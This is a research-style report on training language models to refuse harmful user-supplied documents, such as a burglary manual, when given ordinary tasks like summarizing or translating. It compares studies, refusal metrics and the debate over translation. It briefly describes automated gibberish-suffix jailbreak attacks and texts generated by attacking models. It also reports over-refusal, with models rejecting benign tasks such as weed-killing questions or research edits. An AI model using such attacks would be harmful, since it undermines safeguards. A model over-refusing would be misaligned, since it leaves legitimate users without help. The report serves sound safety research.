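# Training language models to refuse malicious long documents without losing benign tasks

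## Harmful documents, ordinary tasks and refusal training

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse dangerous requests. They also train them to work on whatever text a user supplies, such as an article to summarize or a letter to translate. These aims conflict when a user supplies a dangerous text and asks only for a summary. One remedy is to train the model further on examples of refusing such requests, mixed with examples of helping with ordinary ones. If this training goes wrong, the model starts refusing to summarize news articles too.

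*Cross-Task Defense* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example using a manual for breaking into a secured site. The manual has fewer than 300 words and covers the preparation, the entry and the aftermath. An instruction at the end asks for a three-sentence summary. Before the extra training, Llama2-7B (an open model from Meta with about seven billion parameters) summarizes the manual stage by stage. After the training, it refuses, warns of criminal charges, and offers advice on protecting one's own property.

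### An innocent instruction

Most safety training targets requests in which the instruction itself is harmful, such as asking how to break into a building. Here the instruction is harmless, but the text that comes with it is harmful. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) classifies a task as harmless if the instruction, considered without the user's text, breaks no usage policy. "Summarize this article" is therefore a harmless task whatever the article contains.

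This report calls such an instruction an *ordinary task*. A *harmful document* is a text supplied by the user that the model should refuse to write if asked directly. The next section discusses whether the model should also refuse to summarize such a document.

Defences built for short malicious questions can miss this combination for two reasons. The first is what the models saw in training. In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) conjecture that the data used to make a model useful are full of summaries and translations, often of long documents, while the data used to make it safe consist mostly of chat and short questions. A model trained this way would have seen the word "summarize" followed by a helpful answer many thousands of times, and hardly ever by a refusal. They could not measure this imbalance directly, but their indirect tests were consistent with it.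 Chu and colleagues found that two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, both from late 2025, still process many harmful texts.

The other reason concerns filters that look for strange text. In some well-known attacks, an algorithm finds a string of near-gibberish that makes the model comply when appended to a forbidden question. A filter can catch these strings by their *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one). People rarely write gibberish, so high perplexity is suspicious. A burglary manual in plain English has low perplexity, like any other manual, so the filter probably wouldn't catch it. Fu and colleagues make this argument in the 2024 paper but did not run such a filter on their documents.

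### How refusal training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. It first learns to do this from a huge body of text, during *pre-training*. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model on a much smaller set of inputs, each paired with a prewritten target answer, and adjusts its parameters to make those answers more probable. *Instruction tuning* is supervised fine-tuning with instructions and questions as the inputs.

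For a task on a document, each training item has three parts: an instruction *a*, a document *x* and a target answer *y*. Training pushes up

log p(*y* | *a*, *x*),

which is the sum, over the tokens of the answer, of the log-probability of each token given the instruction, the document and the answer so far. Nothing in the formula cares whether *y* is helpful. Put a harmful document in place of *x* and a refusal in place of *y*, and the item becomes a *refusal example*. A harmless request with a helpful answer is an *affirmative example*. *Refusal tuning*, as the term is used here, means instruction tuning on data that include refusal examples.

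The training set includes affirmative examples because, if every document led to "I cannot", the model could fit the data perfectly by saying "I cannot" after any document. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) established this kind of mixture in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and found that a few hundred already made the models much safer. Their safety examples were short instructions with no document attached. Fu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to documents.

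Besides refusal tuning, preference training can also teach a model to refuse. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers from the model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The main model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Training all seven billion parameters of a model takes a great deal of memory, so Bianchi's group and Fu's group both used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a chosen large parameter matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B with *r* columns and A with *r* rows, and the model then computes with W + (α/*r*)BA instead of W, where α is a fixed scaling number. In Llama2-7B, the adapted matrices measure 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers each. At *r* = 8,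 the value Fu and colleagues chose, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This puts the experiments within reach of a university laboratory, but it is unclear how far findings from small corrections to small models carry over to a developer's full training run.

### Two ways to be wrong

A model that receives a document and an ordinary task can make two errors.

| | Model carries out the task | Model refuses |
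|---|---|---|
| **Harmful document** | Error: harmful processing | Outcome the training aims for |
| **Benign document** | Outcome the training aims for | Error: over-refusal |

The usual measure, which Fu and colleagues used in 2023, is the *task process rate*, the share of inputs on which the model carries out the task instead of refusing. It should be low in the top row and high in the bottom row.

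Judging a model requires both rows of the table, the rate at which it processes harmful documents and the rate at which it processes benign ones. Suppose two models each process 5 of 100 harmful documents, but the first processes 96 of 100 benign ones and the second only 20. They have the same score on harmful documents, yet the second refuses most documents of both kinds and has learned little about which are dangerous. A program that printed "I cannot help with that" for every input would score a perfect 0 on harmful documents, better than either model. The two models differ in *discriminability*, meaning how well their refusals separate harmful inputs from benign ones, apart from how often they refuse overall.

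Researchers have often measured whether models comply with harmful requests but not whether they refuse legitimate ones. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that common safety benchmarks count every refusal as a success and so miss legitimate users who are refused help. Bianchi and colleagues had already found this second error in their own models and called it "exaggerated safety". When the training mixture contained too many safety examples, the models began to reject questions such as how to kill weeds.

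The second error, refusing a benign task, can be harder to judge with documents because a benign purpose often involves an unpleasant text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models sometimes refused to edit human-written posts because they contained hate speech or other offensive material. A researcher who studies such posts has an ordinary reason to want them edited, just as a criminal court has an ordinary reason to want a witness statement translated.

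The task process rate also doesn't measure how much harm an answer does. Labeling the burglary manual's sentiment as "neutral" and translating it faithfully both count as processing it, but only the translation passes on its contents. Chu and colleagues therefore also report a *harmful response rate*, the share of harmful inputs for which a classifier judges the output harmful. The two rates can differ widely for the same model, so they are not interchangeable.

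### Counting refusals

Every figure of this kind depends on how a person or program decides which answers are refusals. The simplest method is to search each answer for stock phrases. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) prints a typical list, which includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". An answer containing a listed phrase counts as a refusal, and any other answer counts as processing, even if it is nonsense. Fu and colleagues used this method in 2023, with a list from earlier research on attacks, and acknowledged that the field needed a more refined one.

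Phrase matching can miss refusals and can also count helpful answers as refusals. Chu and colleagues warn that it can miss refusals worded in new ways, because researchers build their phrase lists from refusals they have already seen. In a sample of 200 answers, Campbell and colleagues' patterns marked 50% as refusals, while the majority of human annotators marked 35%. The patterns included warnings that something "could be misused for" harm, which a helpful answer can also contain.

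Refusals can be harder to detect in document tasks. Chu and colleagues note that a model may open with an apology and then, after a "but" or a "however", supply the content anyway. Detection is even harder in translation. In their 2023 paper, Fu and colleagues show a Gemini-Pro response that declines, in Chinese, to translate a text into Chinese. A check based on a list of English phrases would record that refusal as a finished translation.

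How much this matters depends on the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) still uses phrase matching to measure over-refusal on short questions, where earlier work had found it close to human judgment, but warns that models without instruction tuning do not reliably use the stock refusal phrases. In 2024 Fu and colleagues used a list of such phrases to select the refusals for their training data. A model trained on those refusals will tend to use the listed phrases, so phrase matching is probably more reliable after the training than before it.

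The alternative is to have another model judge, either a small classifier built to spot refusals or a general model given a question such as "Is this text a refusal?" *Measuring What Matters* (2025) cautions that ready-made classifiers were trained on generic data and may not recognize how a particular application refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on answers to short test questions, a classifier named WildGuard agreed with human annotators 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. Both figures cover only the answers on which the annotators agreed with each other, which are presumably the easier ones.

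Judge models sometimes label responses as refusals when people do not. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three annotators reviewed 500 responses that a small judge model had labelled as refusals, and found by majority vote that 136 (27.2%) contained a substantive answer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared the labels of a panel of three judges with human labels on 50 responses. The panel disagreed with the human majority on five, all of which it had labelled as refusals.

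A judge that overcounts refusals makes a model look safer on harmful documents than it is, and more obstructive on benign ones. A phrase list that misses refusals makes the defence look weaker than it is and hides some of the benign tasks the model refuses.

Human labels are the reference for all of this, but people disagree too. In *There Is More to Refusal*, pairs of annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of answers. A written definition helps. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* counts an answer as a refusal if it declines the central request, openly or implicitly, and as a non-refusal if it attempts the request with warnings attached or reports that the request is impossible. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) labels explicit and implicit non-compliance separately. On whether an answer complied at all, its model judge matched the settled human labels for 95 of 100 answers.

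Even a perfect yes-or-no count of refusals would miss some failures on document tasks. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), which tests summaries and translations, separately labels answers that refuse, add a disclaimer, moralize, or quietly soften the explicit details. A task process rate counts a softened translation as a success, but a court that receives one may be worse off than a court that receives a refusal, because it can at least see a refusal.

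### How long is long

The word "long" covers very different lengths in this literature. The harmful documents in the 2024 training study average 703 tokens, roughly 500 words of English, and Fu and colleagues capped each training example at 1,024 tokens. Such texts are longer than a one-line question but shorter than almost anything a lawyer or an analyst would paste into a chatbot. The harmful texts that Chu and colleagues used are shorter, at about 311 tokens on average. Later tests of input length use inputs of many thousands of tokens. The training study did not test whether a model that has learned to refuse a one-page manual would also refuse the same page in the middle of a book.

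## What counts as a correct response to a harmful document

Suppose a model refuses a user's request to translate a dangerous text into French. Fu and colleagues would count this refusal as a success in their 2024 experiment. So would Chu and colleagues, who argue that a model should stop, just as a morally conscious person would stop and report such material if they came across it during a routine job. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, would count the same refusal as an error. To study what happens inside a model when it refuses, they first had to sort refusals into right and wrong ones, and they class refusing to translate harmful-sounding text, or to label its sentiment, as over-refusal.

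Anyone who builds refusal examples has to take a side in this disagreement. If the target answer for "translate this manual" is a refusal, the trained model will look safer to Chu and colleagues and more obstructive to Maskey and colleagues.

### Questions and manuals

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the texts the studies use. Maskey and colleagues count it as over-refusal when a model won't translate "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" into French. Translating that question doesn't teach anyone how to make the gas. The harmful documents in the other two studies mostly contain answers. Fu and colleagues took theirs from the output of models that had complied with malicious questions, and from texts that human annotators had labelled malicious. Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model (one trained to comply with every request) write harmful questions and answer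 them, then used the answers. A person could consistently want a model to translate the question about chlorine but refuse to translate instructions for making it.

The dispute remains, though. Maskey and colleagues define over-refusal as refusing a legitimate task because the content is sensitive. They count translation, sentiment analysis, decryption and answering questions from supplied text as legitimate, and some of their texts are directly harmful instructions. As worded, their definition would also make it an error to refuse the recipe. They make an exception for rephrasing, because a request to rephrase can itself be harmful. For example, they count it as correct when a model refuses to make a call to bomb civilian infrastructure more persuasive.

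Chu and colleagues write that over-refusal "does not occur" in their work because the texts are severe (targeted harassment, encouragement of self-harm, graphic violence) and should not appear even in an explanatory or educational context. This assumption about the data means that no refusal in their study could have counted as an error, and it seems too strong. Someone who receives a threatening letter in a language she can't read has a good reason to want it translated, even though the letter is targeted harassment. Chu and colleagues do accept that over-refusal could occur with milder material, such as a request to explain what a discriminatory term means.

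The two groups that favour refusal also sometimes disagree with each other. Chu and colleagues reproduce an answer in which a model explained that a passage used racist slurs, while partly censoring them and advising against their use. Their annotators labelled the answer harmless, but it would count as a failure under the task process rate because the model carried out the task.

### The case for refusing

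The main argument for refusing is that an ordinary task can give dangerous material to people who would otherwise not have it. Chu and colleagues give the example of an English text describing ways to bully people, which a faithful French translation makes available in French-speaking communities. They connect this to *information hazards*, which are risks of harm from spreading true information.

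The argument about dangerous knowledge may apply to little of their own test material. They illustrate the problem with instructions for a nuclear bomb, but their 1,357 texts fall under harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Only one of the ten categories, with 225 texts on methods of self-harm, mentions instructions in its name. A translated hate post can do harm in a new language, but it does so by insulting or inciting people. The argument applies better to the burglary manual in Fu and colleagues' study.

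Chu and colleagues also compare models with human translators. They write that the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI) requires its members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts about weapon production. IAPTI's *Code of Ethics* is vaguer. Article 2.4 bars members from practices that might favour actions detrimental to the public interest, the law or the profession, but it doesn't mention weapons or refusing a text. One can reasonably infer that a member shouldn't help a bomb-maker by translating a manual, but this needn't rule out translating the same manual for police who have seized it. Article 2.5 also requires members to keep clients' material confidential unless disclosure becomes unavoidable, which is in some tension with the idea that translators should report harmful content.

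Codes from other associations support the same conclusion. McDonough Dolmaya (2011), in *Moral ambiguity*, compared seventeen codes from translators' organisations in fifteen countries. Five prohibited work for illegal, immoral or similar ends, and these prohibitions mostly depended on how someone would use the translation. Only two required translators to inform the authorities or their association. One stated that translators need not ask clients about their motives. All seventeen required confidentiality. According to American Translators Association training material that she quotes, a translator might handle a text differently depending on whether it will serve as evidence in court or in a marketing campaign. A translator who gives a court an exact translation of a death threat is doing the job properly.

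Chu and colleagues suggest that a model could retrieve a professional code before translating and follow its principles. Article 2.4 is so general that this would probably settle few cases, and the model would still have to work out what the translation was for.

### The Mehanna prosecution

Chu and colleagues cite the case of Tarek Mehanna to show that mishandling harmful text can bring legal liability. In 2005, Mehanna began translating Arabic material into English and posting it on at-Tibyan, a website that the First Circuit, the federal court that heard his appeal, described as an online community for people sympathetic to al-Qaeda's views. In December 2011, a jury convicted him on four terrorism-related charges and three connected with false information (Department of Justice, *Sudbury Man Convicted on Terrorism-Related Charges*, 2011).

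Translation played a smaller part in the convictions than this summary might suggest. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed when Mehanna asked the Supreme Court to take the case, three counts concerned material support for terrorism, and prosecutors offered the jury two grounds for them. The first was a 2004 trip to Yemen to look for a terrorist training camp, and the second, which the brief calls an alternative basis, was the translating. The appeals court upheld the convictions on the evidence about Yemen. In a passage that the legal website Just Security quotes, the judges wrote that they had "no occasion to examine" whether the translations would have been enough.

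The trial judge had also told the jury that independent advocacy for a terrorist organisation does not break this law. To convict on the translations, jurors had to find that Mehanna made them in coordination with al-Qaeda or at its direction. The government presented evidence that al-Qaeda had asked the website for translations and that Mehanna knew this. He argued that his work was not coordinated enough to count. No court ruled that translating an extremist text is a crime in itself. The case therefore gives a developer little reason to make a model refuse to translate all such texts, but it does give a reason to refuse a user who says the translation is for a terrorist group.

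### The case for processing

The argument for doing a benign task on a harmful document is that the user already has the document. A model that corrects the document's capitalization or labels its tone "negative" hasn't told the user how to do anything harmful, so refusing protects nobody and leaves the user without help.

Some people need a model to process harmful text for their work. A content moderator may have to decide whether a post in an unfamiliar language is a threat. A lawyer may need a summary of a hundred abusive messages, and a journalist may need a leaked extremist pamphlet in English before reporting on it. Society generally wants these people to read such material, and a model that refuses to help leaves them with slower or less careful methods.

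Researchers who study harmful content need models that will process it, and they use uncensored models when ordinary ones refuse. Chu and colleagues, for example, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, an ordinary open model, each harmful output along with the user's text and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how closely the output followed the text. A model that refused every analysis task on harmful text would have been no use to them. They also had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the message board 4chan to check whether synthetic texts behaved like real ones.

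The claim that the user "already has" the text is the weak point. Someone who can't read Arabic can own an Arabic manual without being able to learn anything from it. The same problem arises with decryption. One of Maskey and colleagues' over-refusal examples is a request to decode a short cipher, which decodes to a harmless string of words ending in "red wine". If it had been a recipe for a poison, decoding it would have given the user the recipe, and the model would have had to decode at least some of the text to identify it.

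### OpenAI's rules on user-supplied text

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec has long treated changing a text differently from creating one. According to a summary by FavTutor, a technology website, an early version exempted translating, paraphrasing, summarizing and classifying from its rules against harmful content.

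The February 2025 version made the exception depend on the kind of content. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the only *prohibited* content was sexual content involving minors, which the model must not produce even by transforming what the user supplied. *Restricted* content included information hazards and sensitive personal data, which the model could transform when the user supplied it. A separate rule required the model to obey the law, which included not producing illegal content. The news site TechYes summarized the approach as transforming sensitive content without creating it.

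Under these rules a model could in principle translate the burglary manual but not write it. The rules also differ from Chu and colleagues' test, which takes its harm categories from OpenAI's policies but expects refusal where the Spec of February 2025 would often have permitted the task. Some of the behaviour they count against OpenAI's models may therefore be what OpenAI intended. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, so the February wording on transformations may no longer be current. GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* discusses a version dated 18 December 2025, which added protections for teenagers.

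### What each task adds

The arguments for refusing and for processing are each convincing for some tasks and weak for others. A reasonable test is to ask what the task gives the user that they didn't already have.

| Task | What the user gains | Refusal counts as correct for | Refusal counts as an error for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment label | A word or two about the tone | Fu and colleagues | Maskey and colleagues |
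| Correcting capitals | A tidier copy | Fu and colleagues | |
| Summary | A shorter version | Fu and colleagues, Chu and colleagues | |
| Translation | The whole text in another language | Fu and colleagues, Chu and colleagues | Maskey and colleagues |
| Polishing or persuasive rewriting | A more effective text | Chu and colleagues, Maskey and colleagues | |
| Extension | New material on the subject | Chu and colleagues | |

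(An empty cell means that none of the three studies scored the task that way.)

Refusing to give a sentiment label for a harmful document has no obvious benefit. When a model corrects the document's capitalization, it reprints the whole text, and a classifier that saw only the output would presumably flag it. But the user could already read the document, so the response gives them only the corrected capitals. The amount of harmful text in a response can therefore be a poor guide to how much harm the response adds.

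How much a summary helps someone do harm depends on the source. A three-sentence summary of a one-page burglary manual is less useful to a burglar than the page itself. But a summary that picked the few workable steps out of several hundred pages of technical notes could save a would-be attacker weeks, even though it added no new information.

A translation keeps all of a document's content and can make it available to people who couldn't read the original, whether the user or others who get the translation. Translating a working recipe for a weapon can therefore do nearly as much harm as writing it, while translating a question about the weapon does hardly any.

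Refusal is easiest to justify for extension tasks, because Chu and colleagues' instruction asks the model to complement and extend the text. The model has to supply harmful material of its own, much as it would if the user had asked for it directly. An exception for transformations doesn't obviously cover this. The models may have added less than the instruction invites, however. Mistral rated how closely harmful outputs followed the user's text on a five-point scale, and extensions averaged 4.84, just below translations at 4.94. GPT-5.2 had the lowest extension rating, 4.14, while the other eight models all scored above 4.8. Perhaps a more capable model has more to add, though the rating is one small model's judgement of another model's output.

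### Choosing refusal examples

If the correct response depends on what the user gains from it, a developer should choose refusal examples by both task and document. Fu and colleagues chose them by document alone. In their mixed training, they paired harmful documents with each of several task instructions, always with a refusal as the target answer, and took their affirmative examples from a general collection of ordinary instructions. A model trained this way would probably learn to refuse any task involving a harmful document, whether the user wants it translated or its sentiment labeled.

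The alternative is to include some harmful documents among the affirmative examples. The burglary manual could appear once with "extend this" and a refusal, and once with "is the tone positive or negative?" and a plain answer. To fit the data, the model would have to use the instruction as well as the document. Fu and colleagues did not try this mixture, and it might weaken the defence by teaching the model that harmful documents are sometimes fine to work on. For summaries, the target could also be a partial answer that names the subject and leaves out the steps.

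Translation is harder because the right response can depend on who wants it and why, and training items usually don't state the purpose. A court clerk and a recruiter for a violent group can send the same instruction and document, and the model has to treat them alike. A developer could add the purpose to the instruction and train the model to translate when told "this letter is evidence in a harassment case", but the recruiter can type that sentence too. The developer therefore has to decide mainly by the document. The model would refuse when a translation would give a workable method to people who didn't have it, and translate when the recipient is the person most likely to ask, as with the threatening letter.

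## Tests of existing models given harmful documents

Even without refusal tuning on documents, chat models refuse to work on some harmful texts. How often they refuse depends on the model, the text and the task. Two studies measured this across many tasks, and their results for translation conflict. Translation was the task that models refused most often in the 2023 study, but the one that most often led to harmful output in the 2026 study.

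### Llama 2 in 2023

In the earlier study, before they tried to train a defence, Fu and colleagues tested Meta's 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. Both models are now old, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers needed documents that a safety-trained model would refuse to write. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set with entries such as "How to commit tax fraud?", used an automated attack to make two models answer them, and kept the answers. They then removed texts that were not in English or were too repetitive, which cut the collection from 8,386 documents to 6,985. Many of these cover the same subjects because they answer the same few hundred requests, so the researchers also grouped them by meaning and took one from each of 1,000 groups. They used a toxicity classifier to pick out the 1,000 most toxic and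 the 1,000 least toxic documents. For comparison, they added the 1,000 longest harmful answers in BeaverTails, a public dataset of model answers that people had labelled safe or harmful.

The models received the documents in eight settings. In seven, the document came with an instruction to summarize it, translate it into Chinese, answer a question about it, label its sentiment, classify it by topic, predict the next sentence, or restore its capital letters. In the eighth, the model received the document alone.

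In the December 2023 version of the paper, Fu and colleagues swapped the labels of the BeaverTails set and the varied set in one table. They corrected this in June 2024, before the paper appeared at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics. The corrected task process rates for Llama2-7B, in percent, are:

| Setting | BeaverTails | Varied | Most toxic | Least toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label sentiment | 34.9 | 19.2 | 10.5 | 31.4 |
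| Summarize | 34.4 | 31.6 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
| No instruction | 32.1 | 17.2 | 7.2 | 24.1 |
| Answer a question | 30.4 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 23.6 |
| Restore capitals | 30.1 | 24.3 | 7.1 | 30.6 |
| Sort by topic | 22.7 | 17.0 | 7.1 | 25.4 |
| Predict next sentence | 19.2 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 21.2 |
| Translate | 7.7 | 10.1 | 2.3 | 19.0 |

On the BeaverTails set, Llama2-7B summarized about a third of the documents and translated about one in thirteen. Across all 6,985 attack-generated documents, the rates were roughly 26% for summaries and 8% for translations, calculated from percentage changes in the paper. The larger model complied more often, summarizing about 46% of the BeaverTails set and translating about 16%, but translation was still the task it refused most. Fu and colleagues call summarization consistently the least defended task. This is nearly right, but on the BeaverTails set the compliance rate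 for sentiment labelling was half a percentage point higher.

On the varied set, the model processed 17.2% of the documents given without an instruction, counting any reply other than a refusal. Asking for a summary raised this to 31.6%, and asking for a translation lowered it to 10.1%. The documents were the same each time, so the instruction must have made the difference. On the BeaverTails set, asking for a summary had a much weaker effect, raising the rate from 32.1% to 34.4%.

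Llama2-7B also summarized the most toxic documents less often than the least toxic ones (17.4% versus 39.0%). This difference is only a rough guide to how the model reacts to dangerous content, because a toxicity classifier mainly detects offensive language and could easily rate a politely worded bomb recipe among the least toxic texts.

These differences between tasks can only appear in a model that refuses some harmful documents. Vicuna-7B, ChatGLM2-6B and Falcon-7B, three other open models of the period, carried out the tasks on almost every harmful document, so Fu and colleagues left them out of the study.

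The researchers also tested Google's Gemini-Pro on 100 documents from the varied set. In the main text, they report that it summarized 28 and translated 4, and they take this as a sign that the gap between summarization and translation extends beyond Llama 2. But they had run all the documents through one long chat session. When they opened a new chat for each document, Gemini-Pro summarized 42 and translated 39, which leaves almost no gap. In a shared session, the model's earlier refusals stay in view and may well prompt further ones, so separate chats are a better test of how it treats a single document. The count of 39 could be somewhat too high, because a search for English refusal phrases misses refusals in Chinese. Even so, the Gemini results give little support to the idea that models in general were much more careful with translation.

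### Uneven training as an explanation

A model may refuse to translate a document that it will summarize. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a suspected imbalance in training data, with many language tasks in instruction tuning and mostly short questions in safety training.

In one indirect test, Fu and colleagues compared the 1,000 longest harmful answers in BeaverTails with the 1,000 shortest and 1,000 random ones. If safety training mostly uses short texts, models should be less careful with long ones. In most settings, the models processed the longest texts most often, as expected. The exceptions were restoring capitals and predicting the next sentence, which the researchers suggest are rare tasks in instruction tuning. That could be true, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The comparison also did not control for subject and severity, which may differ between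 long and short answers.

They also found that a model that has complied with earlier requests in a conversation can become less likely to refuse later ones, which they attribute to a general tendency to try to be useful.

Another of their results fits the explanation better. They had expected Llama 2 to refuse a task more often if its output would be more harmful. A separate classifier scored summaries, translations and recapitalized texts as the most harmful outputs, which is unsurprising because they keep much of the original text. Yet Llama 2 often carried out two of these tasks and rarely the third, so its refusals evidently didn't depend much on how harmful the output would be. Habits that the model learned separately for each task would produce this kind of pattern.

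This explanation doesn't fit the translation results. Fu and colleagues say that instruction tuning includes plenty of both summarization and translation. If that makes a model less likely to refuse to summarize harmful documents, it should also make it less likely to refuse to translate them, but Llama 2 refused translation more often than any other task tested. Some other feature of Llama 2's training must have been involved, and the study doesn't identify it.

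Chu and colleagues later provided more direct evidence about what safety data contain. They read 500 entries from hh-rlhf, a public dataset that Anthropic built for training models to be helpful and harmless, and found none that resembled a translation task. Such tasks are probably very rare in the dataset, because if they made up even 1% of it, a random sample of 500 would have less than a 1% chance of missing them. However, developers also use private data. And if safety training did lack translation tasks, we would again expect a weak defence, which is what Chu and colleagues found in 2026 but not what Fu and colleagues found in 2023.

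### Nine models in 2026

Chu and colleagues tested more models and used a different measure. They kept 50 of the questions that their uncensored model wrote in each of ten categories of harm, and generated five answers to each question, or 2,500 in total. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags text in the same ten categories, flagged 1,357 of the answers, and these became the test documents.

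To check the selection, two annotators labelled 400 of the documents and, after discussing their disagreements, judged all 400 harmful. Before the discussion, their agreement measured 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Each model received every document with each of nine instructions, which gave 12,213 responses per model. Translation, polishing and summarization mostly reuse the user's text. Extension, story writing and explanation combine the text with the model's knowledge. The last three tasks depend mainly on the model's knowledge. Two of them are to write posts about an invented ethnic group, either in the text's style or on its topic, and the third is to suggest ways of spreading the text's message to the public. These three are much less like ordinary tasks, since few people would innocently request them with a hateful text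 attached.

The main measure was the harmful response rate, with OpenAI's classifier again as the judge. In a sample of 600 responses, its labels agreed with those of human annotators 81% of the time. Two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, did about as well, and the other classifiers tested did worse. The agreement figure doesn't show whether the classifier's errors made the harmful response rates too high or too low, and the effect could differ between tasks. For instance, the classifier may have been less reliable on the translations, which were in Chinese, than on English text.

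| Model | Average harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.043 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.087 |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 0.118 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.355 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.389 |
| Vicuna (7 billion) | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 0.438 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.448 |

The judge makes enough errors that the order of the bottom three models means little, but the tenfold gap between Llama 3 and Qwen3 is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

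Chu and colleagues also report how many of the nine tasks produced a harmful response for the average document. This number should be nine times the average rate, and for most models it is at least close. For Llama 3 they give 0.178, which implies a rate of about 0.02 instead of the reported 0.043. One of the two figures is presumably wrong, but Llama 3 has the lowest rate either way.

The team's comparison of real 4chan posts with machine-rewritten versions is a partial check on the use of synthetic texts. The classifier still flagged 184 of the 200 rewritten posts, and models gave almost as many harmful responses to them as to the originals. GPT-5.2, for example, gave 3.20 out of nine for the rewritten posts and 3.27 for the originals. This shows that machine wording makes little difference when the meaning stays the same, but not that the 1,357 test documents resemble what users paste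 into chatbots. Chu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute rates for this reason.

The differences between tasks were as large as many of the differences between models:

| Task | Harmful response rate, averaged over nine models |
|---|---|
| Translation | 0.512 |
| Summarization | 0.400 |
| Explanation | 0.352 |
| Story writing | 0.325 |
| Polishing | 0.319 |
| Extension | 0.268 |
| Suggestions for spreading the message | 0.145 |
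| Posts in the style of the text | 0.095 |
| Posts on the topic of the text | 0.071 |

A model's overall average can therefore understate its rate on the tasks people use most. Qwen3's average of 0.438 includes several tasks on which almost any model scores low, but its rate was 0.956 on translation and 0.740 on summarization.

The low averages at the bottom also include one high rate. Chu and colleagues write that every model except Vicuna stayed below 0.01 on the two post-writing tasks, but their results show a rate of 0.414 for Gemini-3-Pro on posts in the style of the text. The classifier therefore flagged the model's posts about the invented ethnic group as harmful for about two in five documents.

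In one of several smaller follow-up tests, the researchers asked models to write posts about a fictional character from 94 hateful texts, using either only the supplied text or also their own knowledge. The harmful response rate was higher with only the supplied text, by 0.319 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.234 for Vicuna. Neither Llama model produced a harmful response in either version. Other follow-up tests varied the input's length and layout or added safety checks.

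Chu and colleagues conclude that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than text from the user. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that a model writing a post from only a hateful text has little else to include, while a model that may add its own material can dilute the hate.

### Why translation went from best to worst

Part of the conflict over translation comes from the measures. Fu and colleagues counted how often a model did the task, and Chu and colleagues counted how often the output was harmful. Roughly,

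harmful response rate = task process rate × share of processed outputs judged harmful.

Suppose a model agrees to translate 60 of 100 hateful texts and to write posts on the topics of the same 60. The classifier might flag 55 of the translations but only 8 of the posts, because a translation keeps everything in the original. The harmful response rates would then be 0.55 and 0.08, even though the model refused both tasks equally often.

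Chu and colleagues strengthened this effect by using only documents that the moderation classifier had already flagged, then judging the outputs with the same classifier. A faithful translation of a flagged text is very likely to be flagged too, while a summary is more likely to pass because it drops some of the content. The 2026 ranking of tasks therefore partly reflects how much of the document each output preserves.

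The results for Vicuna suggest that the two measures can differ widely. Fu and colleagues found that it processed nearly every harmful document, while Chu and colleagues report a harmful response rate of 0.432. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different versions of Vicuna and different texts. But a model that almost never refuses can still have a harmful response rate below one half if many of its outputs contain nothing the classifier flags.

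The choice of measure can't fully explain why the refusal rate for translation was lower in 2026 than in 2023. A model has to translate a text before it can produce a harmful translation, so its process rate should be at least as high as its harmful response rate. Classifier errors can break this rule, as can replies that apologize and then give harmful content. The nine models in the 2026 study must therefore have translated at least about half of the documents on average. In 2023, Llama2-7B translated 7.7% of the BeaverTails set, and no more than 19% of even the least toxic documents. The models or the documents must account for the rest of the difference.

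The documents did differ. Those from AdvBench requests are largely advice on committing crimes, while those in the 2026 study are mostly hateful, violent or sexual texts or texts about self-harm. A model could reasonably translate a violent scene more often than a guide to tax fraud. But BeaverTails covers a broader mix of harms, and Llama2-7B was even less likely to translate those texts than the varied set. The target language is an unlikely cause, since both studies used translation into Chinese.

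The difference between the two studies seems to come mostly from the models they tested. Both tested Llama2-7B, which was cautious each time and had the second-lowest average rate in 2026. Most of the other models that Chu and colleagues tested were much less cautious, and they largely determine the average for translation. In 2023, Gemini-Pro already translated 39 of 100 documents when each one had its own chat. The strong defence against harmful translation that Fu and colleagues found therefore looks more like a peculiarity of Llama 2, the family they tested most, than something models generally had in 2023 and later lost.

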